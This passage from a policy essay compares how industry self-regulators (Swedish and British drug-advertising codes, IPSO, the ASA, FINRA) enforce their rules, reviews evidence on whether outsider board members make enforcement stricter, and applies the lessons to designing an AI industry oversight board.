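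Rival companies also complain. In April 2025 Almirall complained about Leo Pharma's marketing of Adtralza, a drug for eczema. According to the file at Lif, Almirall attached its earlier letter asking Leo to stop and Leo's reply. In both Sweden and Britain, a company normally has to try to settle with its rival before complaining, and it pays the charge itself if its complaint fails. These rules presumably deter frivolous complaints, and perhaps some valid ones.

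In August 2025 the examiner objected to another piece of marketing for Adtralza. Under a heading about long-term safety, Leo had claimed that the drug was comparable to placebo at week 16. The examiner pointed out in the file at Lif that the official product summary lists several side effects that were more common with the drug than with placebo over those 16 weeks. A busy doctor could easily have missed the discrepancy. Leo answered the objection within two weeks.

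A company that loses before the examiner can appeal to the Information Practices Committee (NBL), a mixed board with a legally qualified chair and eleven other members: six from industry, three representing the general public and two medical experts. Industry members therefore hold half of the twelve seats. Lif appoints the whole committee, but consults a consumer body about the public members and the Swedish Medical Association about the experts. The examiner can also send a case straight to NBL (*Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden*), and complaints from public authorities always go there. A company must obey the examiner's ruling during an appeal unless NBL decides otherwise.

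The penalties are small. When Zetterqvist and colleagues wrote, the fine was about €4,500 for a simple offence, €10,200 for a common one and €15,800 for a serious one. A company that broke a promise made after an earlier ruling could be fined up to about €52,500. The examiner and NBL could also make a company publish a correction, but they had never done so.

Sweden's medicines agency usually accepts NBL's decisions even when it disagrees. In one case, Astellas promoted a bladder drug in a letter to doctors headed "Important information", a label that the rules reserve for news such as side effects and withdrawals. The agency alleged disguised promotion. NBL, a committee appointed by the drug industry, rejected the allegation and so had the final say in practice, even though it was carrying out the public agency's duty.

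### Drug advertising in Britain

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) wrote its code in 1958 and moved enforcement to a separate body, the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), in 1993. Under the process described in PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025*, a case preparation manager first decides whether the company has a case to answer. That manager cannot sit on the panel that later hears the case. If the manager decides there is no case to answer, the complainant can ask an independent referee to review the decision.

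The panel consists mostly of the authority's own staff, including lawyers, pharmacists and former drug company compliance staff. Two members are enough for a hearing, and the panel decides by majority on the evidence both sides submit. The complainant must prove the breach on the balance of probabilities, which can be hard for an outsider with no access to the company's files.

Either side can then appeal to the Code of Practice Appeal Board, where outsiders and industry sit together. It has an independent chair with legal training, up to eight other independent members and up to eight senior executives from drug companies. The independents include doctors, pharmacists, a nurse, a lay member and a patient representative. The ABPI's board appoints all the members, but consults the public medicines regulator, the MHRA, about the independents.

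Independent members must now outnumber industry members whenever the Appeal Board considers a case. When Zetterqvist and colleagues described the board, it had eight members from industry and eight representing other interests. In 2025 it was short of industry members. The authority's list shows only four regular ones, and the chair repeatedly brought in others so that meetings had enough people. Company executives, unlike independent members, serve unpaid, and the board met eleven times that year.

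The Appeal Board hears few cases in full. Of the 119 cases that proceeded from complaints received in 2024, only 14 went to appeal, 13 of them brought by companies. Companies won five outright and two in part. The board overturned 18 of the 35 rulings they challenged. Companies presumably appealed where their arguments were strongest, so these results are weak evidence about the panel's ordinary work, and the parties accepted 96% of all its rulings without appealing. But the board does not automatically uphold the panel, and most of the rulings it overturned had gone against companies.

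A company that loses must promise in writing to stop the conduct and take all possible steps to avoid repeating it. It also pays an administrative charge for each matter it loses. A matter is roughly one allegation, and a case can contain many. In 2025, ABPI members paid £5,000 per matter if they accepted the ruling and £13,000 if they appealed unsuccessfully. The charges help pay for the system, and the PMCPA insists that they are not fines.

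Clause 2 of the code is for the worst conduct, activities that discredit the industry. The authority advertises Clause 2 breaches in the medical press, and the company pays part of the cost. The Appeal Board receives reports on every case and can add an audit, a public reprimand, a correction or an order to recover promotional material. It can also report a company to the ABPI, which may suspend or expel the company.

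Breaches were found in 69 of the 119 cases from complaints received in 2024, and 16 cases involved Clause 2. The Appeal Board imposed extra sanctions in two cases, for a total of two public reprimands and two audits. It required no corrections and reported nobody to the ABPI for suspension.

Enforcement is also slow. Cases from 2024 took 52 weeks on average, or 66 if someone appealed, and an advertising campaign may well have ended by then. The panel can make a company suspend its material during an appeal if the material threatens patients' safety or the breach is serious, but it did not do so in any case from 2022 onwards. Newer cases seem to move faster. PMCPA's *2025 Annual Report*, an online summary, gives the most common completion time as 32 to 40 weeks for 2025 complaints, compared with 48 to 56 weeks previously. But the slowest 2025 cases had not finished, so the improvement is probably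 smaller than it looks.

### Nine years of drug rulings

Zetterqvist and colleagues compared how the two systems performed between 2004 and 2012. They read the bodies' constitutions and procedures, then collected every complaint and ruling from the period, except those about animal medicines and breaches that a company had successfully appealed. They compared what companies paid with what they earned from drug sales. They also examined 40 serious rulings on diabetes and urological drugs to see what the companies had done.

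Sweden recorded 536 cases in breach and Britain 597, more than one a week in each country. Misleading claims were the most common offence. One British advertisement claimed there were no long-term cardiovascular concerns about the diabetes drug Actos, although it could cause or worsen heart failure. In another case, Novo Nordisk promoted a diabetes drug in a newspaper supplement before the drug was licensed. The two countries' enforcers classed about a fifth of their cases as particularly serious.

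Although the totals were similar, complaints came from very different places.

| Source of complaint, 2004–2012 | Sweden (916 complaints) | Britain (933 complaints) |
|---|---|---|
| The enforcer's own monitoring | 430 (47%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| Drug companies | 255 (28%) | 243 (26%) |
| National medicines regulator | 99 (11%) | 7 (0.8%) |
| Health professionals | 68 (7%) | 370 (40%) |
| Other individuals, including company staff | 34 (4%) | 192 (21%) |

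The rest came from other organisations and, in Britain, from cases that the authority's director opened after media criticism, a company's own admission or a suspected broken promise. The British authority had the same duty to monitor promotion as the Swedish examiner, but the researchers found little sign that it did so. Doctors filled part of the gap by complaining, and they still seem to. Of the 100 complaints from 2025 that the PMCPA took forward, 61 came from people who said they were health professionals, though it could verify only 15 of them.

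Between 2009 and 2012, the charges averaged €447,000 a year in Sweden and €765,000 in Britain, or only about 0.014% and 0.005% of the companies' sales. For comparison, Zetterqvist and colleagues cite an estimate that drug companies in the United States spent 9% of their sales on promotion in 2010.

They also compare the charges with US whistleblower suits, in which the Justice Department recovered nearly $10.5 billion between January 2009 and September 2012. That was about 0.8% of American prescription sales, more than fifty times the Swedish share. The comparison is a little unfair because those suits targeted fraud against the government rather than overstated advertising in general, but the gap remains very large even after a generous allowance for this.

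Britain used non-financial penalties more than Sweden, whose only such measure was publishing its rulings. Over the nine years, Britain ordered 20 audits and 11 public reprimands, and three rulings led to a company's temporary suspension from the ABPI.

Zetterqvist and colleagues conclude that self-regulation failed to deter misconduct. The number of breaches alone can't establish this, because a diligent enforcer finds more of them. Repeat offending is better evidence. Seven companies committed serious breaches more than ten times each: Pfizer, Bayer, GlaxoSmithKline, Novo Nordisk, Novartis, AstraZeneca and Eli Lilly. They are among the world's largest drug companies and run more advertisements, so size explains some of this. But it doesn't explain why a company would disregard rulings or break undertakings. In Sweden, Bayer kept claiming that its impotence drug Levitra worked rapidly, in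 terms the drug's licence did not support, despite three successive rulings against it. In Britain, 33 cases involved a company breaking an undertaking.

The pattern has lasted, with five of the seven repeat offenders from 2004 to 2012 among the twelve companies that the PMCPA found in breach of Clause 2 over complaints received in 2024. In 2025, companies paid £1.64 million in administrative charges and £91,000 for audits and advertising, or about €2 million in total at that year's exchange rates. That is more than twice the earlier average, before adjusting for inflation, but still a small amount when spread across a national drug industry.

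The medicines bodies are therefore moderately good at finding and stopping individual advertisements that break the code, but poor at making misconduct expensive. Sweden's examiner catches breaches that nobody has complained about, and Britain's authority takes complaints from anyone and publishes detailed reasons for its decisions. Both did much more than the chemical industry did under Responsible Care in the 1990s, but a large company could treat their charges as a routine marketing cost.

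### British newspapers

The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) has regulated most of Britain's large newspapers since 2014. Publishers set it up after a phone-hacking scandal and a public inquiry had discredited its predecessor. Membership is voluntary, and the Guardian, the Financial Times, the Independent and the Evening Standard handle complaints themselves instead of joining.

A reader who thinks an article broke the Editors' Code can complain to IPSO, whose staff reject most complaints at once. If the staff investigate, the newspaper and the reader can settle. If they don't settle, the case goes to a Complaints Committee, which has a lay majority and some members with press experience. The committee can order the newspaper to print a correction or the ruling, but it cannot require an apology. A dissatisfied complainant can ask an independent reviewer to check whether the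 process was flawed, but cannot reargue the case.

IPSO can also fine a publisher up to £1 million after a standards investigation, which examines the publisher's wider conduct. By May 2026 it had never opened one or fined anyone, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026). A Royal Charter created the panel to certify press regulators, and IPSO has declined to join that system, so the panel is hardly neutral, but IPSO doesn't dispute the record.

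The threshold for an investigation partly explains this. Sparkes and Chivers (2026) write in *Untrusted and unaccountable* that a publisher's breaches must be both serious and systemic, and they blame this on the press executives who, in their view, control IPSO. They work for Hacked Off, which campaigns for stricter press regulation. Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors’ Code breaches in 2025* (2026) gives the test as "serious and/or systematic", which would be easier to meet. IPSO has never decided that a publisher met the test under either wording.

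The same article describes how IPSO handled a case that might have warranted an investigation. In 2024 the Jewish Chronicle published a freelance journalist's series of articles about the war in Gaza, and the articles later raised serious concerns. IPSO looked into the circumstances, worked with the newspaper during the first half of 2025, and was satisfied because the newspaper had quickly removed the articles and apologised. This may have been a sensible way to correct one publisher, but it gave others no example of IPSO using its power to fine publishers up to £1 million.

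IPSO upheld 53 complaints in 2025, a number that both its critics and its defenders use. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, complained in March 2026 that IPSO upheld only 1% of complaints. The actual share was slightly lower, since IPSO received 6,534 complaints in 2025. IPSO replied, in Press Gazette's *Lisa Nandy 'really concerned' by lack of complaints upheld by IPSO*, that its committee had ruled on 115 complaints and upheld 46% of them. It has also claimed that 68% of investigations ended favourably for the complainant, a figure that counts 193 settlements as well as the 53 upheld complaints and leaves out 191 duplicate complaints.

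All three percentages are correct. The 1% is the least useful because the total includes complaints about publications that IPSO doesn't regulate and many complaints about the same article. Ofcom, the statutory broadcasting regulator, upheld just 0.03% of its complaints in the first eight months of 2025, but a low rate like this doesn't show that a regulator is powerless. The 68% depends on counting every settlement as a good result, though a tired complainant may settle for very little.

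IPSO's better argument about fines is its claim that it works with publishers early, before problems become serious enough to justify one. If that were working well, newspapers would probably stop repeating the same kind of breach, but the Express website has not. IPSO ruled against a headline there which claimed that a killer had gone free "because he was black", and Press Gazette's *Express website rapped over headline claiming killer was freed* (2026) reports that this was the fifth Express online headline to break the code that year. Even if no single breach justified a fine, a run of them at one title looks like the kind of problem a standards investigation is for.

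Impress, a smaller rival, has the certification that IPSO lacks. The Charter requires a certified regulator to have a board with no serving editors and a majority independent of the press, and the power to fine a publisher up to 1% of turnover, with a ceiling of £1 million. The Press Recognition Panel, which certifies regulators, also reviews them periodically, and its *2025 Cyclical Review of IMPRESS* was the third such review. This system is stronger on paper, but membership is voluntary, so Impress can't do much about newspapers that prefer a more lenient regulator. Its members are mostly small, independent and local publishers, and most major publishers remain outside the certified system.

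### British advertising

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) cannot impose fines. Advertisers, agencies and media companies write the code that covers most advertisements through a separate committee, and they fund the system through a small levy on advertising. The ASA's council decides whether an advertisement broke the rules. About two-thirds of its members come from outside the industry, and the rest have experience in advertising.

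Anyone can complain for free. Staff drop complaints that raise no issue under the code and settle straightforward ones informally, usually when the advertiser agrees to change or withdraw the ad. In a formal investigation, the advertiser must provide evidence for its claims, staff draft a recommendation, and the council votes. Either side can ask an independent reviewer to send a flawed ruling back to the council.

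ASA handled most of its 2025 investigations informally, according to its *2025 complaints and cases in context*. It resolved 25,397 cases that year, counting all complaints about one advertisement as a single case, and investigated 3,177 of them. It handled 2,794 of these informally and took action in nearly all. It formally investigated the other 383 and upheld complaints in 279.

An advertiser that loses a case has to withdraw or amend the advertisement, and the ASA publishes the ruling with the advertiser's name. For a well-known brand, the bad publicity is enough of a deterrent. If a firm doesn't care about that, the industry can ask newspapers, poster companies and websites to refuse its advertising, and it can make persistent offenders submit future posters for approval before they appear. Refusal works because most advertisers need somebody else's space, and the owners of that space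 belong to the same system. It works less well on a firm's own website or social media account, where there is no publisher to refuse the advertisement.

If these measures fail, the ASA can refer an advertiser to Trading Standards, which enforces consumer law locally and can take the advertiser to court. It can refer broadcasters to Ofcom, which can fine them or revoke their licences. Few cases get that far, but an advertiser that ignores the council knows its case may go to a body with legal powers.

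### American brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit organisation that regulates brokerage firms in the United States. It is much closer to a public regulator than the British and Swedish bodies are, because nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Public governors outnumber industry governors on its board, which sets policy and doesn't try ordinary disciplinary cases.

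FINRA staff inspect firms, study trading records, and follow up complaints and tips. When its enforcement lawyers think a firm or broker broke the rules, the case usually ends in a settlement that records the violation and the penalty. A contested case goes to a panel made up of a hearing officer, who is a lawyer employed by FINRA, and two people who work or have worked in the industry. The losing side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a committee of industry and non-industry members, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and finally to a federal appeals court.

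The body with the strongest sanctions in the four industries therefore lets industry people form a majority at first hearings, even though its board has a public majority. Who sits on the board and who decides cases are separate questions, so a code's founders could get one right and the other badly wrong.

FINRA regularly censures, fines and suspends firms and individuals, orders them to repay customers, expels firms, and bars people from working for any member. In June 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million more, for failings that included misleading customers and letting its systems fail during heavy trading. The fine was roughly 6% of Robinhood's revenue for the previous year. No British drug company has paid the PMCPA anything like that share of its sales, though one firm's worst case isn't comparable with an industry average.

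FINRA differs most from the others in the effect of expulsion. A newspaper that leaves IPSO can keep printing, and a drug company that the ABPI suspends can keep selling medicines. But a firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business, because the law requires it to be a member.

| Body | Who decides cases | Appeal | Heaviest sanctions available | Sanctions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish examiner and NBL | An examiner, then a board with industry in half the seats | From the examiner to NBL | Charges up to about €52,500; published corrections | €447,000 a year in charges, 2009–2012; no corrections |
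| PMCPA | A staff panel | A board with an independent majority | Audit, public reprimand, report to the ABPI for suspension or expulsion | From 2024 complaints: 69 cases in breach, two reprimands, two audits, no reports to the ABPI |
| IPSO | A committee with a lay majority | Review of the process only | Fine of up to £1 million | 53 complaints upheld in 2025; no fines ever |
| ASA | Staff for informal cases; a council with an independent majority for formal ones | Independent reviewer can send a ruling back | Media refusal; referral to a public enforcer | 279 cases formally upheld in 2025 |
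| FINRA | A hearing officer and two industry panellists | Mixed council, then the Commission and the courts | Large fines, bars and expulsion | All in regular use; $57 million fine for Robinhood in 2021 |

### What the totals leave out

It is tempting to rank the five bodies by the last column, but the totals depend heavily on who was looking.

By early December 2025, IPSO had ruled against the Express twelve times that year, according to one trade-press count. *Express business coverage found to have breached Editors' Code 12 times* (Brooker, 2025) reports that the same reader made all the successful complaints. Without him, the Express might have had no recorded breaches that year, even with the same headlines. IPSO's annual report gives the Express six breaches because it counts them by the date a complaint entered its system, not the date of the ruling.

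Complaint totals vary even more. IPSO received 38,658 in 2022 and 6,534 in 2025, but that drop doesn't by itself show that newspapers became more careful. Press Gazette's *Misan Harriman coverage* reports that in 2026 people used a form on a campaign website to send over 100,000 complaints about coverage of Harriman, then chair of a London arts centre. IPSO doesn't respond to AI-generated complaints, but it did rule on Harriman's own, clearing The Times and the Daily Mail and finding against the Express.

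The PMCPA's income from administrative charges rose from £874,000 in 2023 to £1,643,000 in 2025, mainly because it completed and billed more cases. It had hired more panel members and was clearing a backlog. Neither worse conduct in drug marketing nor a tougher regulator was the main cause, and the proportion of cases with a breach was falling at the time.

In Sweden, breaches fell by 23% between 2004 and 2012, but the number of promotional items that companies submitted fell by 41%, so the examiner found more breaches per item. Companies may simply have advertised less, or differently. Zetterqvist and colleagues avoided claiming that conduct had improved.

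They also list reasons why their own count of breaches is probably too low. When one drug company persuades another to withdraw an advertisement, there is usually no case report. The enforcers may drop a minor matter once a company promises to fix it. A sales representative's conversation with a doctor leaves no record for an examiner to read, so it is hard to prove what either person said.

The method of detection also affects which offences appear in the record. Over the nine years, 17 of Britain's 100 serious cases involved the rules on meetings and hospitality, including a Bayer meeting that offered doctors 75 minutes of medical content followed by champagne and a gourmet dinner. Sweden recorded no serious breaches of its equivalent rules. Its examiner worked mainly from advertisements, and it received no complaints from current or former industry employees, who made 45 complaints in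 Britain. Swedish companies may also have offered less lavish hospitality.

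## Does it matter who sits on the board?

Most of the bodies that judge drug companies, newspapers and advertisers give outsiders some of the votes, because people reasonably doubt that an industry will punish its own members. The evidence on whether this makes enforcement stricter is mixed. Much of it comes from American licensing boards, and it suggests that outside members make little difference unless the board also has staff, information and a voting rule that lets outsiders decide a case.

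### The argument for a mixed board

Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer that trained its model for an extra week after testing, tells the board that the week was routine maintenance. A board member who works as an engineer at a rival company would know how much a week of training can change a model and which logs to ask for. She would also benefit from a lenient ruling, because a strict one would bind her own company, which may want to do the same thing later.

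Industry members sometimes prefer strict enforcement against a rival. The engineer's company might welcome a delay to Larch, just as drug companies report each other's advertisements. But enforcement matters most for rules that every firm finds expensive, and rivals share an interest in interpreting those rules loosely.

Independent experts can check what the engineer says, and they have no model to release. But they may depend on the industry for research money, consulting work, access to models or their next job. Public members have no such ties, but most of them can't tell whether a week of training is maintenance, and they have other commitments. People who can't follow the evidence tend to trust whoever explains it most confidently, which on this board may well be the engineer.

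Since each group has a serious defect, a board with both may be able to combine the engineers' knowledge with the public members' lack of a stake. Giving the public some seats doesn't guarantee either of the two things this requires: that engineers share what they know with people who may vote against them, and that the voting rule prevents industry and its allies from blocking a finding.

### Tripartism

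*Responsive regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) makes the best-known theoretical case for bringing in outsiders. It starts from a regulator and a firm that deal with each other for years. If an inspector knows the firm well and has some discretion, the firm can admit its faults early and the inspector can help fix them instead of suing. Both sides save money and the public gets better compliance. But the same familiarity also makes it easier for the firm to win over or bribe the inspector.

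The usual remedies for regulatory capture are to limit inspectors' discretion, move them to new posts every few years, or give one agency many industries to oversee. *Tripartism* points out that they also make cooperation harder, so a government that uses them loses some of the benefit of cooperation that it wanted to protect.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose adding a public-interest group as a third party, an arrangement they call tripartism. The group sees all the information the regulator sees, joins the regulator's negotiations with the firm, and has the same legal power to act against the firm. The regulator can still forgive a breach, but it has to expect that the group will find out and may bring the case itself. Because the regulator knows this, the group might rarely need to bring a case.

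A public member of a self-regulatory body's board can vote on the cases that reach the board, but usually can't see the files on cases that staff have dropped, and has no power to pursue a dropped case alone.

Ayres and Braithwaite worry that firms can capture the third party too. A group that wants to keep its seat may avoid annoying the firms, and a firm can offer the group's leaders donations or jobs. They propose making the seat contestable, so that a group that becomes too lenient can lose it to a tougher rival. That might work in environmental policy, which has many campaigning groups. AI safety has fewer, and a number of them rely on the same few donors. The opposite danger is that an overzealous group punishes every small fault, and firms stop admitting to any.

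They also conclude, to their own surprise, that some forms of capture are desirable. A regulator may look captured when a firm talks it out of prosecuting, but the public can still gain if the firm then complies more fully than it would have under threat.

*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, objects that Ayres and Braithwaite don't take seriously enough the subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and doubts that their proposals would make regulation serve the public better. The objection has force, because a public-interest group also has donors to please and a cause to promote. But every possible judge has interests, so the practical question is whether a group's interests would lead it to excuse the firms, and theory can't settle how often that would happen.

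### Twelve members and seven votes

Industry can capture a board even if it holds only a third of the seats. Suppose a board has four members from industry, four experts and four members of the public, and needs seven votes to find that a firm broke the code. In Larch's case, the industry members vote for Larch and the public members vote against it. If all four experts also vote against Larch, the finding passes by eight to four. If two of them depend on industry funding and vote with industry, the result is six to six and the finding fails.

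| What happens | Votes for and against a finding | Rule: seven votes needed | Rule: majority of those voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experts and public members vote against Larch | 8–4 | Passes | Passes |
| One expert votes with industry | 7–5 | Passes | Passes |
| Two experts vote with industry | 6–6 | Fails | Fails |
| Two experts step aside because of a conflict of interest | 6–4 | Fails | Passes |
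| One expert votes with industry and one public member is absent | 6–5 | Fails | Passes |

Industry therefore needs only two of the eight outsiders to side with it. If each expert independently has a one-in-four chance of doing so, and everyone else votes as before, about 26% of sound cases will fail. If the chance is one in two, about 69% will fail.

Conflict-of-interest rules can make things worse when the board needs a fixed number of votes. If the two dependent experts step aside, Larch still escapes, just as it would if they voted in its favour, because the six remaining votes against it are one short. The founders of a code can avoid this by counting only the members who vote, or by appointing substitutes who have no connection to the firm.

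Requiring a larger majority makes this problem more severe. If the board needed nine votes, industry could block every finding without persuading anyone.

### What licensing boards show

American states license doctors, nurses, hairdressers and many other workers through boards that decide who may practise and who loses a licence. The boards are useful for testing the argument because states give outsiders different numbers of seats and sometimes change the numbers. They are an imperfect model for a voluntary code because a doctor who dislikes a ruling can't resign from the system and keep practising.

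Licence-holders control nearly all of these boards, according to Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, who examined the legal membership of all 1,790. Control by practitioners can cause problems under competition law, and North Carolina's dental board lost a case over this at the Supreme Court in 2015. CSEL's *A Cosmetology Board Capture Index* (2020) found that the cosmetology boards in New York and North Dakota had no public members, and that only those in Arizona, Arkansas and California had a public majority.

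Medical boards have received the most careful study. *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (Law and Hansen, 2009) used data on 65 boards from 1993, 1996, 1999 and 2003 to count how often each board removed a licence, restricted one or penalised a doctor in some other way. The average was about seven actions a year per 1,000 doctors. Because doctors may differ from state to state, Law and Hansen looked at how a board's own rate changed when its structure changed, compared with boards whose structure stayed the same.

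Boards that became independent of their state government took 1.66 more disciplinary actions per 1,000 doctors, an increase of 23.5% over the average. An extra full-time staff member per 1,000 doctors was associated with 0.28 more actions, or about 4%. Both estimates are statistically significant only at the most lenient of the usual thresholds. One more board member per 1,000 doctors was associated with 1.14 more actions, and the statistical evidence for this result was stronger. The share of board members who weren't physicians had no statistically significant effect on any type of discipline.

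That last estimate is too imprecise to show that outsiders make no difference. Given its margin of error, raising the outsiders' share by ten percentage points could have led to anything from about 0.6 fewer actions per 1,000 doctors to 1.6 more, and the top of that range would be a substantial improvement.

Lillvis and McGrath (2016), in *Directing Discipline*, extended the data to 2006 and found less discipline on boards with a larger share of outsiders. In their main model, a ten-percentage-point rise in that share was associated with about 1.5 fewer actions per 1,000 doctors, against an average of eight. They suggest that doctors discipline each other more when the profession has more freedom to govern itself. Another of their models measured state politics by party instead of ideology and covered 946 yearly observations of boards instead of 683. In that model, the estimate shrank to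 about 0.6 and was no longer significant. Because the result depends so much on the model, it is a poor reason to remove public members from boards.

By contrast, an older study by Dolan and Urban, which Law and Hansen discuss, used data from 1960 to 1977 and found that boards with more non-physicians disciplined doctors more often. Law and Hansen suspect that the period explains part of the difference. In the 1960s doctors had great prestige and faced little scrutiny, so a non-physician on the board might have been the only person pushing for discipline. By the 1990s, insurers, patients and lawyers were all pushing for it. Dolan and Urban also did not control for lasting differences between boards, which could have produced their result even if the non-physicians had no effect.

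The studies agree more about independence from the state government. Elizabeth Graddy and Michael Nichol studied the regulation of doctors and nurses and found, contrary to their expectations, that merging boards into a central state agency significantly reduced disciplinary actions. CLEAR's *Beating the "Boondoggle"* reports this finding, which supports its own argument against such mergers. Graddy and Nichol thought central agencies might have received less money than the separate boards they replaced. If so, their result partly reflects resources, as do Law and Hansen's results on staff and board size. Pendo, a law professor at Saint Louis University, likewise writes that past reviews have linked severe discipline to adequate funding and staff, and to independence from both politicians and the profession.

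All of these studies count disciplinary actions. Such counts, like counts of rulings under a code, mean little unless we also know the number of offences. *Health Licensing Boards and Governance Structure* (Bonelli, 2003) reports that regulators criticised a yearly ranking of medical boards by number of serious actions because it assumed that every state has the same proportion of bad doctors. Minnesota's health boards commissioned the review, so they may have welcomed this criticism, but it is correct. If a new public member frightened doctors into behaving better, the number of actions might fall.

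Cause and effect could also run the other way. After a scandal, for example, a legislature might add public members to a board that was about to become stricter anyway. Law and Hansen found that earlier changes in discipline didn't predict changes in a board's make-up, which is evidence against this explanation, but they had too few years of data to rule it out.

No medical board in Law and Hansen's data had a majority of outsiders, which is the most important limitation for anyone designing an AI board. On most boards, outsiders held between 10% and 30% of the seats. Law and Hansen understood that boards usually needed near-unanimity, which would give a few outsiders some influence, but they had no specific information on the voting rules. They acknowledge that under a simple majority rule, their data would vary too little to test whether outsiders matter. The studies therefore provide some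 evidence about adding a second outsider to a board of ten, but almost none about giving outsiders eight seats out of twelve.

### Inside the room

Statistics can't show why a board lets someone off. Allensworth spent four years watching licensing boards in Tennessee and interviewed more than 180 people from 28 professions for her book *The Licensing Racket* (2025). She told Freakonomics Radio that at the first meeting she attended, a medical board gave a licence back to a doctor who had traded drugs for sex with 11 of his patients. The board spent most of the hearing discussing how to make him work with a chaperone without his patients learning why.

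None of the board's members knew the doctor or had anything to gain from his return, and Allensworth avoids the word "corruption" for that reason. They would have had nothing to report on an ordinary conflict-of-interest form. But most of them were physicians, and they sympathized with a colleague who had started out much as they had and then lost his way. Members of an AI board who have all rushed to finish a model before a launch could easily feel the same sympathy.

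In another of Allensworth's examples, the boards failed to act at all. Federal agents arrested about 30 medical professionals in Tennessee for dealing opioids. The boards could suspend licences in an emergency, but for meeting after meeting they didn't mention the arrests. When she asked why, people told her that the accused had a right not to incriminate themselves and that the criminal trials would produce better evidence. Those are fair reasons to delay a full hearing, but they don't explain why the boards didn't use their emergency power.

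Allensworth observed that the boards' full-time lawyers and staff often knew better than the members but had no power to overrule them. Licence fees paid the salaries of the boards' investigators, and the doctors on the boards wanted to keep those fees low for other doctors. Allensworth would give more of the work to state employees.

Her evidence comes mostly from one state, and the most shocking hearings are the easiest to remember. She wants the state's employees to have more control, while Law and Hansen found that boards independent of the state government tended to impose more discipline. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Law and Hansen's "independent" boards could decide cases without consulting another department, but physicians still dominated them. A board could have that freedom and also let professional investigators run its cases, which would fit both the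 statistics and her observations.

### A seat without the facts

The Global Network Initiative shows what outsiders can achieve when they have board seats but lack key information. Technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors set it up in 2008 to deal with government pressure on companies to censor or spy on their users. Its corporate members came to include Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook, according to Computerworld's *NSA surveillance revelations prompt EFF resignation from Global Network Initiative*. Outside assessors examined how the companies handled privacy and free expression.

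The campaigners accomplished a fair amount. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, spent two years helping negotiate the founding principles. It also coordinated opposition to a British surveillance bill and worked with other members on legal and technical questions. It considered the outside assessments one of the initiative's most significant achievements.

In 2013, leaked documents revealed two secret programmes of the US National Security Agency, PRISM and BULLRUN, that affected the security of companies in the Global Network Initiative. The government had barred the companies from telling their partners in the initiative what it had done. EFF resigned from the initiative that October. It wrote in its resignation letter, quoted in Help Net Security's *EFF leaves the Global Network Initiative*, that this secrecy undermined the initiative, which depended on companies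 being frank in confidential discussions about how well they could protect users. EFF also said it could no longer put its name to joint statements, and it doubted that audits, "no matter how independent", would uncover what governments did in secret.

The initiative publicly argued that the law should change. In July, it had joined companies and campaigners in asking the US government to allow more openness about surveillance (Global Network Initiative, 2013). Shortly after the resignation, *GNI Applauds Tech Company Letter on Surveillance Reforms* (Global Network Initiative, 2013) praised six companies for asking senators for reforms and called for these to protect people outside the United States too. EFF didn't dispute the companies' good faith, acknowledged that they wanted permission to say more, and supported the groups that chose to stay.

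Staying was defensible, since a campaigner who leaves loses her access. But EFF was right about the assessments. The public trusts a joint statement partly because a critic of the companies has signed it, and a critic who signs without knowing the facts gives the companies credibility they may not deserve. Less than three years later, Labowitz and Posner (2016) announced their centre's departure too, in *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*.

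An AI code could avoid part of this problem. If Larch withholds its training logs from the board because they are commercially sensitive, the code can make access a condition of membership and require board members to keep the logs confidential. But a code can't override government secrecy. If government testers find something alarming in a developer's model and the developer isn't allowed to tell the board, the public members will vote unaware of it, much as EFF signed statements without knowing about PRISM.

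### Appointments, money and staff

A headcount also leaves out who chose the members and who can remove them. The Swedish drug industry's association, for instance, appoints even NBL's public members. They may still be independent, but anyone who wants a second term has a reason to avoid displeasing the association. *Privatizing Professional Licensing Boards* (1999), which examined legal and medical boards in Georgia, California and Massachusetts, concluded that adding citizen members can make a board more acceptable without protecting the public. It was more hopeful about citizen members whom the public selects democratically. For a private AI body, it would be more practical to let consumer groups, universities or a public agency choose the public members for a single fixed term, with removal only for misconduct.

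Members also have to attend meetings. The Badger Institute, a Wisconsin think tank critical of heavy licensing, read the minutes of the state's boards and found that the few public members were often absent. The job may be more to blame than the people, since a public member gives up working days to hear about someone else's profession, while a doctor on a medical board is at least protecting her own. Paying public members properly and giving them an adviser who doesn't work for the industry would help.

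A self-regulatory body's funders can also weaken it without changing its board. In Tennessee, low fees kept investigations small, so doctors didn't have to vote for leniency in any particular case. AI developers could likewise underfund a body that renews its budget every year. A levy fixed for several years would make this harder, because no firm could cut it after an unwelcome ruling.

A board without its own staff depends on what the accused firm chooses to tell it. Bonelli reports that researchers for the National Council of State Boards of Nursing found benefits in letting boards hire or contract with their own investigators and lawyers, and that effective boards did not micromanage their staff. FINRA's own staff inspect firms and bring the cases, which may help explain why its industry-majority panels can still be strict.

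The power to open cases matters as much as the power to decide them. In 2012, the Medical Board of California was criticized after the Los Angeles Times reported that overuse of legally prescribed drugs had played a part in nearly half of southern California's 3,700 prescription-drug deaths between 2006 and 2011. The newspaper reported that 0.1% of the area's doctors had written the prescriptions behind 17% of those deaths. It also found that the board generally acted on complaints about specific patients and didn't look for wider problems in a doctor's practice. After legislators threatened to dissolve it, the board promised to fill 14.5 vacant posts and train its investigators to search the state's prescription database for reckless prescribers, as Lillvis and McGrath recount. Legislators got these promises without changing the board's membership. But a power to open cases can also go unused,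 as IPSO's power to launch standards investigations has.

### The small pool of AI experts

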